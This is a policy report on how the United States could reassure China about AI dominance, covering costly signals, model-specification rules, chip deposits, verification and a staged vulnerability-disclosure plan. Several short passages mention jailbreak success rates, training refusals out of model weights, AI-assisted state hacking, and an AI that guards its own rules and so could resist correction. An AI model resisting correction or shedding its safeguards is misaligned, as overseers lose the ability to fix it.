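AI might give a country a decisive strategic advantage, and with it lasting dominance, by designing new weapons or running cyberattacks or influence campaigns that nobody could resist. The country would also need to protect itself well enough that even nuclear retaliation would do only bearable damage. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any of this is possible.

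*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views of the danger. James Fearon, whose work on costly signals appeared earlier, argues that AI will not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders who fear a rival is close to being able to disarm them may strike first, even if the fear is groundless.

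Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. A country only months ahead could then gain a lead that its rivals couldn't close. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

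An advantage on this scale would weaken ordinary promises in two ways, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem and the type shift problem. The first is that a penalty that hurts a country today might mean little once AI had made that country much richer and stronger. If the American economy grew tenfold, a forfeit worth 10 percent of its present output would be worth only 1 percent of its new output. The second is that leaders are replaced over time, and great power may change how those who hold it behave. No government has ever held such power, so past restraint is weak evidence of what one would do with it.

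### Why a hostile leader would pay for the signal

Patell and Guest model the difficulty as a game between a leading state and a rival. The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival does not. The leading state decides whether to accept a loss to send a signal. The rival then either starts a preventive war, which hurts both, or waits. If it waits, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

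Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading state would lose 40 by fighting the war. It would gain 100 from dominating the rival if it is aggressive, and nothing if it is restrained. The rival will wait only if it sees the leading state signal by giving up an amount *m* that it cannot recover.

1. A restrained state ends with −*m* if it pays and −40 if it does not, because the rival attacks. It will pay any price up to 40.
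2. An aggressive state ends with 100 − *m* if it pays and −40 if it does not. It will pay any price up to 140.
3. To put off the aggressive state, the price would have to exceed 140, and the restrained state would have refused long before that.

A hostile state therefore has more reason than a benign one to win the rival's trust, so accepting a loss to win it proves nothing about a state's intentions. Installment costs fail in the same way, because the state bears them however it uses its power. Kydd's model had a more hopeful result because a hostile player that cooperated in the first round gave up the gain it could have made by cheating. In this game all the gain comes at the end, so a hostile state loses nothing by waiting.

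A reducible cost works better because it depends on what the state does later. The leading state hands over something worth *m* and recovers it only if it leaves its advantage unused. An aggressive state would then net 100 − *m* by using its advantage and zero by holding back, so it holds back once the deposit reaches 100. Both kinds of state would make the deposit, so the rival still would not know which kind it faced, but it would be safe from either.

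The same calculation applies to tying hands if somebody would really impose the penalty for a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone would. Like Yoder, they are unsure that voters would punish their government for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other governments usually respond by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation. A foreclosure guarantee does not depend on the size of a penalty, because a state that cannot dominate its rival gains nothing from wanting to.

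A change of government can undo even a promise that the rival believes. Suppose domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war. It will wait only if it puts the chance of domination at one in ten or less. If each new president had a 5 percent chance of abandoning restraint, the chance that at least one of the next three would do so would be about 14 percent. The rival would then have reason to attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

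### How a rival's doubts lower the bar

The game assumes the rival knows the advantage is coming. A real government would probably doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy others. Patell and Guest conclude that these doubts make restraint much more practical, because the United States only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would fight. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the assurance also only has to last until then.

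With the same invented costs, the rival waits if the three chances multiplied together come to no more than one in ten.

| What the rival believes | Chance that such an advantage is possible | Chance that the United States will get it | Highest chance of hostile use at which the rival still waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certain of both | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| It doubts both | 50% | 50% | 40% |
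| It doubts both, then sees a convincing American disclosure | 50% | 90% | 22% |

The last row is a problem for any paired disclosure. When the United States proves that it has a powerful capability, it removes one of the doubts that had kept the rival calm, so it needs to offer a stronger assurance than before. Patell and Guest see a similar risk in some of their own measures, since a new rule about AI weapons may suggest that such weapons are coming.

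Sarah Kreps thinks the doubts are the greater danger, because states miscalculate when they cannot see what their rivals can do. She favours enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress through published test results and figures on computing power. Her view applies to a rival that had imagined something worse than the truth, while the table applies to one that had underestimated the United States.

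The table also covers only war, and a rival usually loses less by racing than by fighting. If racing would remove the danger at a loss of 10, the rival would race at a quarter of the chances in the last column. An assurance good enough to prevent an attack may therefore do very little to prevent a race.

### Rules for models and for presidents

AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule that models respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. Adding the rule would take little effort, and anyone in Beijing could read it.

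A rule trained into a model would not bind the US government very tightly. Training sometimes fails. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an official American test of a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, in which American models complied with 8 percent of plainly malicious requests and a DeepSeek model with 94 percent. An army that held a model's weights would not need a jailbreak, because it could cheaply train the refusals away. Patell and Guest would therefore add official procedures, including audits whenever someone removes the rule and a public process for changing it. These would slow down a government that wanted to cheat, but China could not see whether secret users followed them.

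The most ambitious offer would be a foreclosure guarantee, under which every American AI system would refuse to help dominate another country. The refusal would have to cover far more than weapons, because an AI that refused to design a missile might still make discoveries that others could use in one. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule. But safety researchers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a system that protected its own rules in this way could resist correction. If those rules contained a mistake, both Americans and Chinese would be less safe.

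Congress could restrain presidents more directly. A president must report most uses of force within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Successive administrations have argued that they did not need its approval for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. An attack by AI might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week, so it would not have covered such an attack. A president can also tell only eight leaders of Congress about some covert operations, and can keep renewing that limit.

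Patell and Guest propose laws that would close these gaps and stop the Pentagon from hiding details of its most secret AI-derived weapons from most members of the committees that oversee it. Beijing could read such laws and watch whether presidents obeyed them in smaller conflicts, so the laws would be better evidence than a speech. They would do most to stop a president who wanted to act alone, but little if Congress shared his aims. Congress has not passed any of the three war powers bills that Patell and Guest cite.

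### Hostages and shields

A deposit of AI chips would expose the United States to a penalty that did not depend on voters or Congress. The United States would keep a large number of its chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States could keep using the chips until then but would never get them back, so there would be no date after which it could safely break its word.

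The first difficulty is that a deposit large enough to stop an aggressive government might be more than any government would agree to, and one that seemed large today might soon look small. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or even depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more abundant. The United States might also seize the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

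The host country's engineers would have physical access to machines running valuable American models and might copy the models. China could bribe or threaten the host into seizing the chips on a pretext. Chips also age quickly, so the United States would have to keep replacing them to maintain the value of the deposit. Few countries are both independent enough to defy Washington and friendly enough for Washington to trust with its chips.

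Patell and Guest also consider weapons locked so that they can fire only after an enemy has attacked, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields in 1987. China would have to believe that the locks worked, that the United States had no large arsenal without them, and that nobody could fool the weapons. American commanders might fake an attack to unlock their own shields, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each government would also bargain for unlocking conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler lock, which would only have to detect a missile's location, could stop the missile from working inside a rival's airspace.

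Soviet planners feared that the United States could strike first and then use Reagan's missile defences to stop a weakened retaliation. Even perfect locks would not remove that fear, because other American weapons could still carry out the first strike. Active shields would therefore reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal.

The last of these mechanisms is automatic punishment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a mild form of it, since sanctions returned unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A stronger form might be a device that cuts the power to American military data centres if it detects an American first strike. But an enemy would have a strong incentive to trigger the device falsely, and a false alarm could disarm the United States in the middle of a crisis.

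Patell and Guest call the chip deposit, the shields and the automatic punishment speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today. Most of the measures it could adopt soon are the ones that would constrain it least.

### What a rival could check

Before relying on limits of this kind, a rival would have to check that the AI systems it can see lack the dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them, and that no powerful systems exist elsewhere. Patell and Guest take these two requirements from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues (2025).

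*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) starts with computing power, because people can count and trace AI chips and only a few companies make them. It also explains why nuclear inspection is a poor model. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a calculation leaves no physical trace on a chip. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb, and nobody can make a similar forecast for AI.

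| What a rival would want to know | How it could check | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a known data centre has | Inspection, sales records and electricity use | Workable if the owner cooperates |
| Where a chip is | A location check on the chip | Proposed in American legislation to stop smuggling |
| What the chips are computing | A secure processor that watches the data going in and out | Might need several years of development |
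| Whether a model can do something dangerous | Tests of the model | Tests can reveal an ability but cannot prove that none exists |
| Whether a claim about a secret model is true | Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing else | Far too expensive for most uses |
| Whether hidden data centres exist | Accounting for chips, spying and whistleblowers | No method gives certainty |

The secure processor is the most ambitious of these. Ammann helped to design one version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, so she is judging her own proposal. It would enforce the rules on the chip itself, blocking forbidden work such as a training run above an agreed size, without sending details to anyone. Representatives of several countries would have to approve any rule change. It resembles the sensor that let inspectors in the 1980s recognise a banned missile without learning how the permitted one worked.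 But Chinese officials would have to trust locks on chips designed in America, and Pakistan's officials were similarly wary of relying on American locks.

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification. They find that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), stress that it is hard to verify a negative, such as the claim that no AI system is willing to help conquer another country.

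Past smuggling suggests that finding every hidden chip would be hard. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites three men whom Singapore charged with misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. If sellers can lose track of chips that they have strong legal reasons to follow, a foreign inspector would have even more trouble tracking them.

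Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, doubt that a general agreement on AI could work, because inspectors would have to see a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. Separating the two would help a rival watch the systems that worry it most, but a government could still use a civilian model for military purposes in a crisis.

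### What each shared benefit would leak

The United States could also give China a direct interest in American progress. If China gained from American AI, it would lose less by falling behind and have less reason to race.

Two proposals borrow from the history of Atoms for Peace. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and keep other countries from undercutting their rules. "The IAEA Solution," by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a bargain in which a leading country shares its technology with those behind it, and they stop racing in return. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest giving countries cheap access to the best models if they agree not to build their own.

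Such a bargain suits a country that is far behind, because a country with no frontier laboratory loses little by promising never to build one. China, however, would give up an industry that is close to catching up, and would then depend on the country it feared. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

| Offer | What China would gain | What it could leak | Could the United States take it back? |
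|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Fewer accidents with its own models | Techniques for controlling models, which also make them more useful | No |
| Shared defences | Early repairs to its software | Flaws in systems that others have not yet repaired | Not the repairs, but it could stop sending new ones |
| Access to American models | Their services, without the cost of building them | Answers on which to train rival models, and a tool for hacking | Yes, at once |
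| AI chips | Computing power | The ability to train any model | Only with reliable locks, or if the chips stay abroad |
| A joint laboratory | A share of the results | Almost everything its staff learn | Not what they had learned |

Safety methods look like the best of these offers. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by last year, and none had disclosed testing whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chinese companies could therefore gain a good deal from shared methods, and Americans would be safer if they did. But a method that makes a model obey its developer can also make it obey a military commander, so the two governments would have to choose methods that mainly prevent accidents.

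Shared defences would be more valuable and more dangerous. With Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. The United States could answer a complaint from Chinese analysts about Project Glasswing by giving Chinese software makers the same help. But many of the flaws would be in programs that Americans also use, and China's intelligence services could exploit them before American users installed the fixes. The safest approach would be to tell developers in both countries about a flaw at the same time, once a fix existed.

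Chinese access to American models has already caused trouble. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American models on a large scale by training on their answers. In November 2025 it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. About four of the intrusions succeeded. These are good reasons for Washington to limit access. But an access agreement that Washington could cancel overnight would not reassure Beijing much, because even a hostile United States would be glad to have China depend on a service it could switch off.

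The most far-reaching offer would be a joint laboratory where American and Chinese researchers built the most advanced models together, so that neither government could gain a secret lead from that work. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed a similar arrangement, international ownership of nuclear plants. Ding's research on nuclear safety suggests that complicated methods can be passed on only through close daily work, but the same work would teach both teams how to build stronger models. The laboratory would reassure the two governments only if both gave up similar work elsewhere, and neither could yet prove that it had no hidden data centre.

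The United States could withdraw most of the offers that would leak least, so they would be weak assurances. By contrast, China could keep a technique, a repaired program or a trained engineer whatever happened later.

### The case for deterrence or a commanding lead

Hendrycks and Khoja reject reassurance about superintelligence altogether. They write that Russia, for example, "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use. They add that even a sincere promise of restraint would not remove the danger, because the government making it might lose control of its AI.

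"Superintelligence Strategy" favours deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, starting with mild steps such as covert interference and escalating if the rival continued. The paper predicts that states will accept inspection only once this threat is in place, because governments will not build costly checking systems without a strong reason. Cold War history offers some support for this, since the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to most of their inspections only after each could destroy the other.

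Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat would work. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that nobody could say exactly when a rival had gone too far, and that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing creates most of these dangers with or without their plan, and that deterrence can work even if its limits are somewhat vague.

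MAIM still requires assurances, though deterrence may make them easier to enforce. As Schelling argued about threats in general, a state gains by stopping only if it believes that stopping will keep it safe. A Chinese government that gave up a training run under threat of sabotage would want to know that the Americans would not complete one of their own and would leave Chinese data centres alone.

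Anthropic makes a different case for American strength. It wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, mainly by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It fears that China's government would use the best AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all say they may relax their safeguards if others do, which supports this argument. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when the United States is well ahead.

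The lead may also be achievable. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But Anthropic would profit from a policy that held back its Chinese competitors. A wide gap also gives laboratories that are behind more reason to skip safety tests, even if it relieves the pressure on those in front. And Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to grow into "a durable lead in AI itself." Chinese officials could accept a temporary lead more easily than one meant to last, so that statement may influence them more than the invitation to talk about safety.

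Dodge and Hochberg, who published with the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, trust China least. They argue that Beijing wants rules on AI because American courts would enforce them while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies ignored them. They say that China, being behind, would gain from anything that slowed everyone else. They cite Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control, and add that Atoms for Peace spread the technology it was supposed to control. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny China chips, software and talent.

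Their argument about unequal enforcement is a serious objection to any agreement that depends on domestic law and cannot be checked. It is less convincing as an argument against all limits. The weaker side usually gains something when the stronger one stops, but both may still be better off, as the United States and the Soviet Union were when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The objection is also weaker against restraint as Patell and Guest define it, because an American promise about the use of force does not depend on China keeping a promise of its own.

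### The case for restraint and resilience

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, other states have a strong reason to fight before anyone gets it, and a rushed project is more likely to lose control of what it builds. The paper also argues that a race would undermine liberal democracy. It treats the situation as a trust dilemma, like the Stag Hunt, and favours international cooperation. However, a game theory model published by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that states will continue to have good reasons to speed up, though the model leaves out much of the real competition.

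Mazarr accepts that the United States must not fall decisively behind, but he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is right, no single moment will let one country disarm all the others. The United States and China could formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States could show restraint each time it gained a new AI capability. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. He relies more on resilience, including better-protected power grids, dispersed data centres and enough strength left after an attack to retaliate.

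Gradual progress would also help with the problem in Patell and Guest's game. If advantages came in many small steps, an aggressive state could gain by abusing each one, and a state that repeatedly held back would forgo those gains. That would bring the situation closer to Kydd's model, in which early restraint is informative about a state's intentions. If the change came suddenly, a hostile state could wait for it before acting.

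Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They would protect the industry that builds AI and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. These steps do not depend on trust, and a country that can survive a surprise has less reason to panic. But the steps could still worry a rival, because a country that hides and hardens its data centres is harder to inspect, and one that can ride out retaliation is closer to a decisive advantage.

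*AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another American think tank, uses "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad. On this view, China's progress in AI matters only if it endangers the American homeland, which nuclear weapons make unlikely. The United States should therefore spend less on policing the world and more on chips, energy and data centres. This shift would not reassure Beijing about how the United States would use a decisive lead, and a boom in American AI might alarm it. But China can see ships and bases much better than a model's instructions. If the United States withdrew forces from Asia, Beijing would have better evidence of American aims than any model specification could provide, though Japan and Taiwan would be less protected.

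The two camps disagree less about building AI than their language suggests. Mazarr and CSIS want the United States to keep investing heavily, and Patell and Guest do not ask it to give up its lead. They disagree with the advocates of dominance about whether the United States should accept limits on how it uses that lead, and about how much weight it should give to its rivals' fear. People who expect China to act the same whatever the United States does will see little point in such limits.

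### What China could offer

China made its one large public offer on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for the global governance of AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss the offer as an attempt to write the rules and speed the flow of technology to China, in a passage that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. Their suspicion is reasonable up to a point. China would like to host such a body whether or not its aims were hostile, so the proposal reveals little about its intentions.

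China could make better offers by giving up things that a hostile government would want to keep. American agencies reported in 2024 that a group of Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had gained lasting access to critical American infrastructure. Patell and Guest mention that this access might already let China shut off power to important data centres. If China planned to sabotage American AI, it would be very reluctant to give up this access. American investigators could see some of the hackers leave, though they could never be sure they had found them all.

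Beijing could also prevent China's most dangerous models from being released for free download. Chinese companies would lose users and influence abroad, and anyone could see whether they complied. Americans would benefit, because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. But the restriction might look like secrecy, as such plans did when they were reported in July 2026. Beijing could address that concern by letting foreign experts test a model before deciding whether to release it.

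China would find it harder to disclose its total computing power. It is probably well behind, and an exact figure would show Washington how well the chip controls were working and where to tighten them. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for inspection flights, when it had fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and relied partly on secrecy to protect them. Chinese leaders would have more reason to agree if the United States promised not to use the figures against them and could make that promise believable.

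## How a disclosure with reassurance could be carried out, step by step

Suppose an American laboratory tests an unreleased AI model and finds that it can break into widely used software. Within a week the model finds 60 serious flaws in an operating system, a database and a web server that banks, hospitals and power companies in both the United States and China depend on. The laboratory tells the White House, which must decide what to tell Beijing. The case and its figures are invented. It resembles Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos, except that the laboratory has announced nothing yet, so Washington can still plan the disclosure and the reassurance together.

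### Whether to tell Beijing at all

A theoretical case for saying nothing comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to build the first powerful AI and finds that teams usually behave more dangerously when they know more about each other. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's care and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

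If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 over a bitter enemy, it chooses a care level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams take risks, but they win only when their rivals are weak too. Teams are most careful when they do not know even their own capability, because they cannot tell whether taking less care would help. The table applies the model's formulas to a race between two teams.

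| Enmity (*e*) | Highest possible capability (µ) | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more relative to skill. In this case, it is safer for each team to know both teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

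*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It adds luck and a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Under its formula, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 60 percent of the time when decisiveness is 2, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, a state that can see it is far behind tends to give up the race, and close rivals gain too little from recklessness to risk it.

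Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but offered no proof. Americans believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close contest, and Eisenhower sped up an American satellite programme that he had given low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. But Khrushchev's claim was false, so this would have exposed his weakness.

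The model's implications for the hypothetical case depend on how one expects AI to develop. Chinese laboratories are probably only months behind American ones. Showing both sides exactly how close they are would be dangerous if a lead of a few months could become permanent, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, but openness would probably help if progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects.

More recent work also gives reasons both for and against disclosure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can see whether the other is doing so. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that telling Beijing it is behind could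 make Chinese developers less careful. Its main findings came from exploratory analysis, and its players risked only their own rewards, whereas a reckless laboratory endangers others too.

None of these models quite fits Washington's decision. In the two models of states and teams, nobody chooses what to reveal, the list of competitors is fixed, and the danger is an accident rather than an attack. They also concern a competitor's overall strength, whereas Washington would reveal one particular result and could do so without disclosing how far ahead American laboratories are in general.

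Washington also has to consider how long it could keep the model secret. Suppose it thinks Beijing has a 60 percent chance of learning about the model within a year, through spies, leaks or its own research. Silence would have at most a 40 percent chance of keeping Beijing calm, so a disclosure with an offer would be the better choice if its chance of success were above 40 percent. The laboratory could also report the flaws to the software's developers without mentioning the model. That would protect users in both countries, and it is the best choice if Washington expects Beijing to treat any disclosure as a threat. However, reports of 60 serious flaws in one week would make many people suspect a new AI model.

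### Disclosure on condition

A state might want to reveal its strength but fear what else its rival would learn. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. One has a strong army, but its rival doubts this and demands too much. The strong country could let inspectors in to see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. The rival knows only that the weak point is in one of two places. If a sneak attack on the right place would gain the rival 10 and one on the wrong place would lose it 12, guessing would lose it 1 on average, so it is not worthwhile. After an inspection, the rival could attack and gain 10 for certain. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two may fight a war that proof of the army's strength would have prevented.

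DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure depend on what the other side has committed itself to do. Each country would hand its decision to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other country's device. Each device would reveal its country's secret only if the other device would do the same and carry out an agreed settlement. Otherwise it would reveal nothing and carry out a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that countries with such devices can reach any efficient settlement that leaves each at least as well off as it would expect to be under the punishment.

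If two programs each waited for the other to decide first, neither would finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by giving each program a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. If that chance is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game by exploiting it. They also suggest letting copies of two AI agents inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would delete its contents if either copy tried to take out something the other had refused to share.

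No government could do this today. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough or able to commit themselves firmly enough. Washington could only approximate it by dividing its information into parts and releasing each one after Beijing had done something in return. Unlike the devices, this would leave whichever side moved first exposed for a while.

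### A possible sequence

The timetable below would suit the hypothetical case if developers could repair most of the flaws within a month.

| Day | Step | What Washington still withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory sends the flaws to the software's developers without saying how it found them | The existence of the model |
| 30 | Washington tells Beijing privately what the model can do | Its methods and weights, and any flaw without a fix |
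| 33 | Developers publish the fixes worldwide, and the laboratory and Washington make public statements | The same |
| 47 | Beijing's reply is due | Further test results, unless Beijing has replied |
| 120 | The two governments review the arrangement | Whatever they have not agreed to extend |

Washington would reveal the results that Beijing needs to know, namely which software the model broke into, how often it succeeded and how much human help it had. It would keep the laboratory's training methods secret, because they would help Chinese companies build their own models. But even the results can encourage imitation by showing that such a model can be built. If Beijing doubts the claim, Washington could demonstrate the model on a test network in a third country that both governments trust, while keeping the weights on American computers.

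Washington should tell Beijing privately before it tells the public, as Bidgood and Revill advise, although Osgood wanted a state to announce each step publicly before taking it. Chinese officials could then prepare a reply before journalists asked for one. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) recommends building on existing routes for dialogue, and the new incident channel would be an obvious choice. The warning comes only three days before publication because Chinese intelligence agencies could search the named programs for the flaws and exploit them before users installed the fixes. If the news leaks, Washington should publish its prepared statement immediately, and the developers should release whatever fixes they have.

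A private message also keeps the news from other American laboratories for a little longer. Every competitor in the industry would learn from a public announcement, even one meant for a single government, that such an AI model was possible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *e* at 1 and µ at 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk under full knowledge from 42 to 67 percent.

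The laboratory and the government should each speak about what they control. The laboratory's engineers can answer technical questions about what the model did, but they cannot promise how the United States will use it. The government can say that it has not used the flaws and will not use them before the fixes are out. Chinese officials may find a technical notice from engineers less threatening than one from the White House, but they may also dismiss it as advertising. The main risk is that the two statements contradict each other, particularly if American intelligence agencies want to keep a few of the flaws for spying. The White House has to settle whether they can do so before day 30. If it cannot, the laboratory should publish its technical notice alone, without any claims about American policy.

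The offer should be useful to Beijing immediately. Anyone can install published fixes, so the extra benefit would be timing. On day 30, operators of hospitals, banks and power grids in China would receive the same three days' warning and protective instructions as American operators. This would answer IDC analysts' complaint about Project Glasswing. The developers should write the fixes from the laboratory's descriptions, since Chinese engineers might suspect a hidden weakness in code from an American AI company. If a fix is late, the operators could still receive advice on switching off the vulnerable feature.

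This offer would also be a better signal than many in the earlier cases, because a United States that planned to attack Chinese networks would lose 60 ways of doing so. A hostile government might still hold back the ten flaws most useful for an attack without Beijing knowing. Washington could make that harder by giving Beijing a hash of the full list on day 30. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a text but does not reveal the text. When Washington revealed the list at the review, Chinese experts could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had removed a flaw. They still would not know about flaws the laboratory had never listed.

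Washington should also say what response from Beijing would lead to the next step. It could ask Beijing to name a technical contact, promise not to use the flaws against systems that still lack the fixes, and report one serious flaw that Chinese researchers have found in software that both countries run. In return, Washington would share the results of its next tests. This resembles Osgood's approach, and Beijing could check or carry out most of it without revealing much. Because the requests could sound like a list of demands, Washington should accept a different but comparable offer, such as test results from a Chinese laboratory.

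A larger exchange might eventually follow, such as the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, which needs no outside enforcer. But when being ahead is very valuable, that bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is a suitable size, and neither government could be sure that it was.

Finally, the two governments should set a date for review. Either could then stop without breaking a promise, and they could adjust the terms if one country's AI had improved much faster than the other's. But governments can use a deadline to bargain, especially if a trade truce ends the same week. If they cannot agree on new terms by day 120, the exchange of test results should lapse, but the warnings about flaws and the direct contact between technical staff should continue.

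### If Beijing sees a threat

Chinese security officials could reasonably take the message to mean that the United States can now break into their banks. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says there are many chances for misunderstanding during transitions to advanced AI, because countries are reacting to expectations about the future. He also warns of "self-induced fears" about what the technology will do.

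In the worked example at the start of the report, a rival facing a state of strength 0.9 raced if it expected a harm of more than 30. Suppose Beijing starts with even odds that the disclosing government is hostile, and thinks that 80 percent of benign governments and 50 percent of hostile ones would hand over these fixes. After receiving them, it would put the chance of hostility at 38 percent and the expected harm at about 35, so it would still race. A second, equally informative signal would lower the chance to 28 percent and the harm to 25, and Beijing would not race. Opening the full list of flaws early could provide that signal, but only if Beijing thought a hostile government that had already handed over the fixes might still refuse to open the list.

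Washington would therefore do better to bring that step forward than to repeat that it means no harm. It should also avoid further claims of American superiority, which would raise Beijing's estimate of the danger again. If Chinese forces went on alert, Washington should pause using the model on foreign software and tell Beijing, although Beijing could not verify the pause.

### If Beijing takes the fixes and gives nothing

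Beijing might install the fixes and miss the deadline for its reply. Washington would still have lost little, since American hospitals needed the same fixes. It would have given up 60 possible ways into Chinese networks, but the laboratory would have closed most of them anyway by reporting the flaws to the developers. Before making the offer, Washington should check that no part of it would be a mistake if Beijing didn't reply, and leave any part that would be for a later step.

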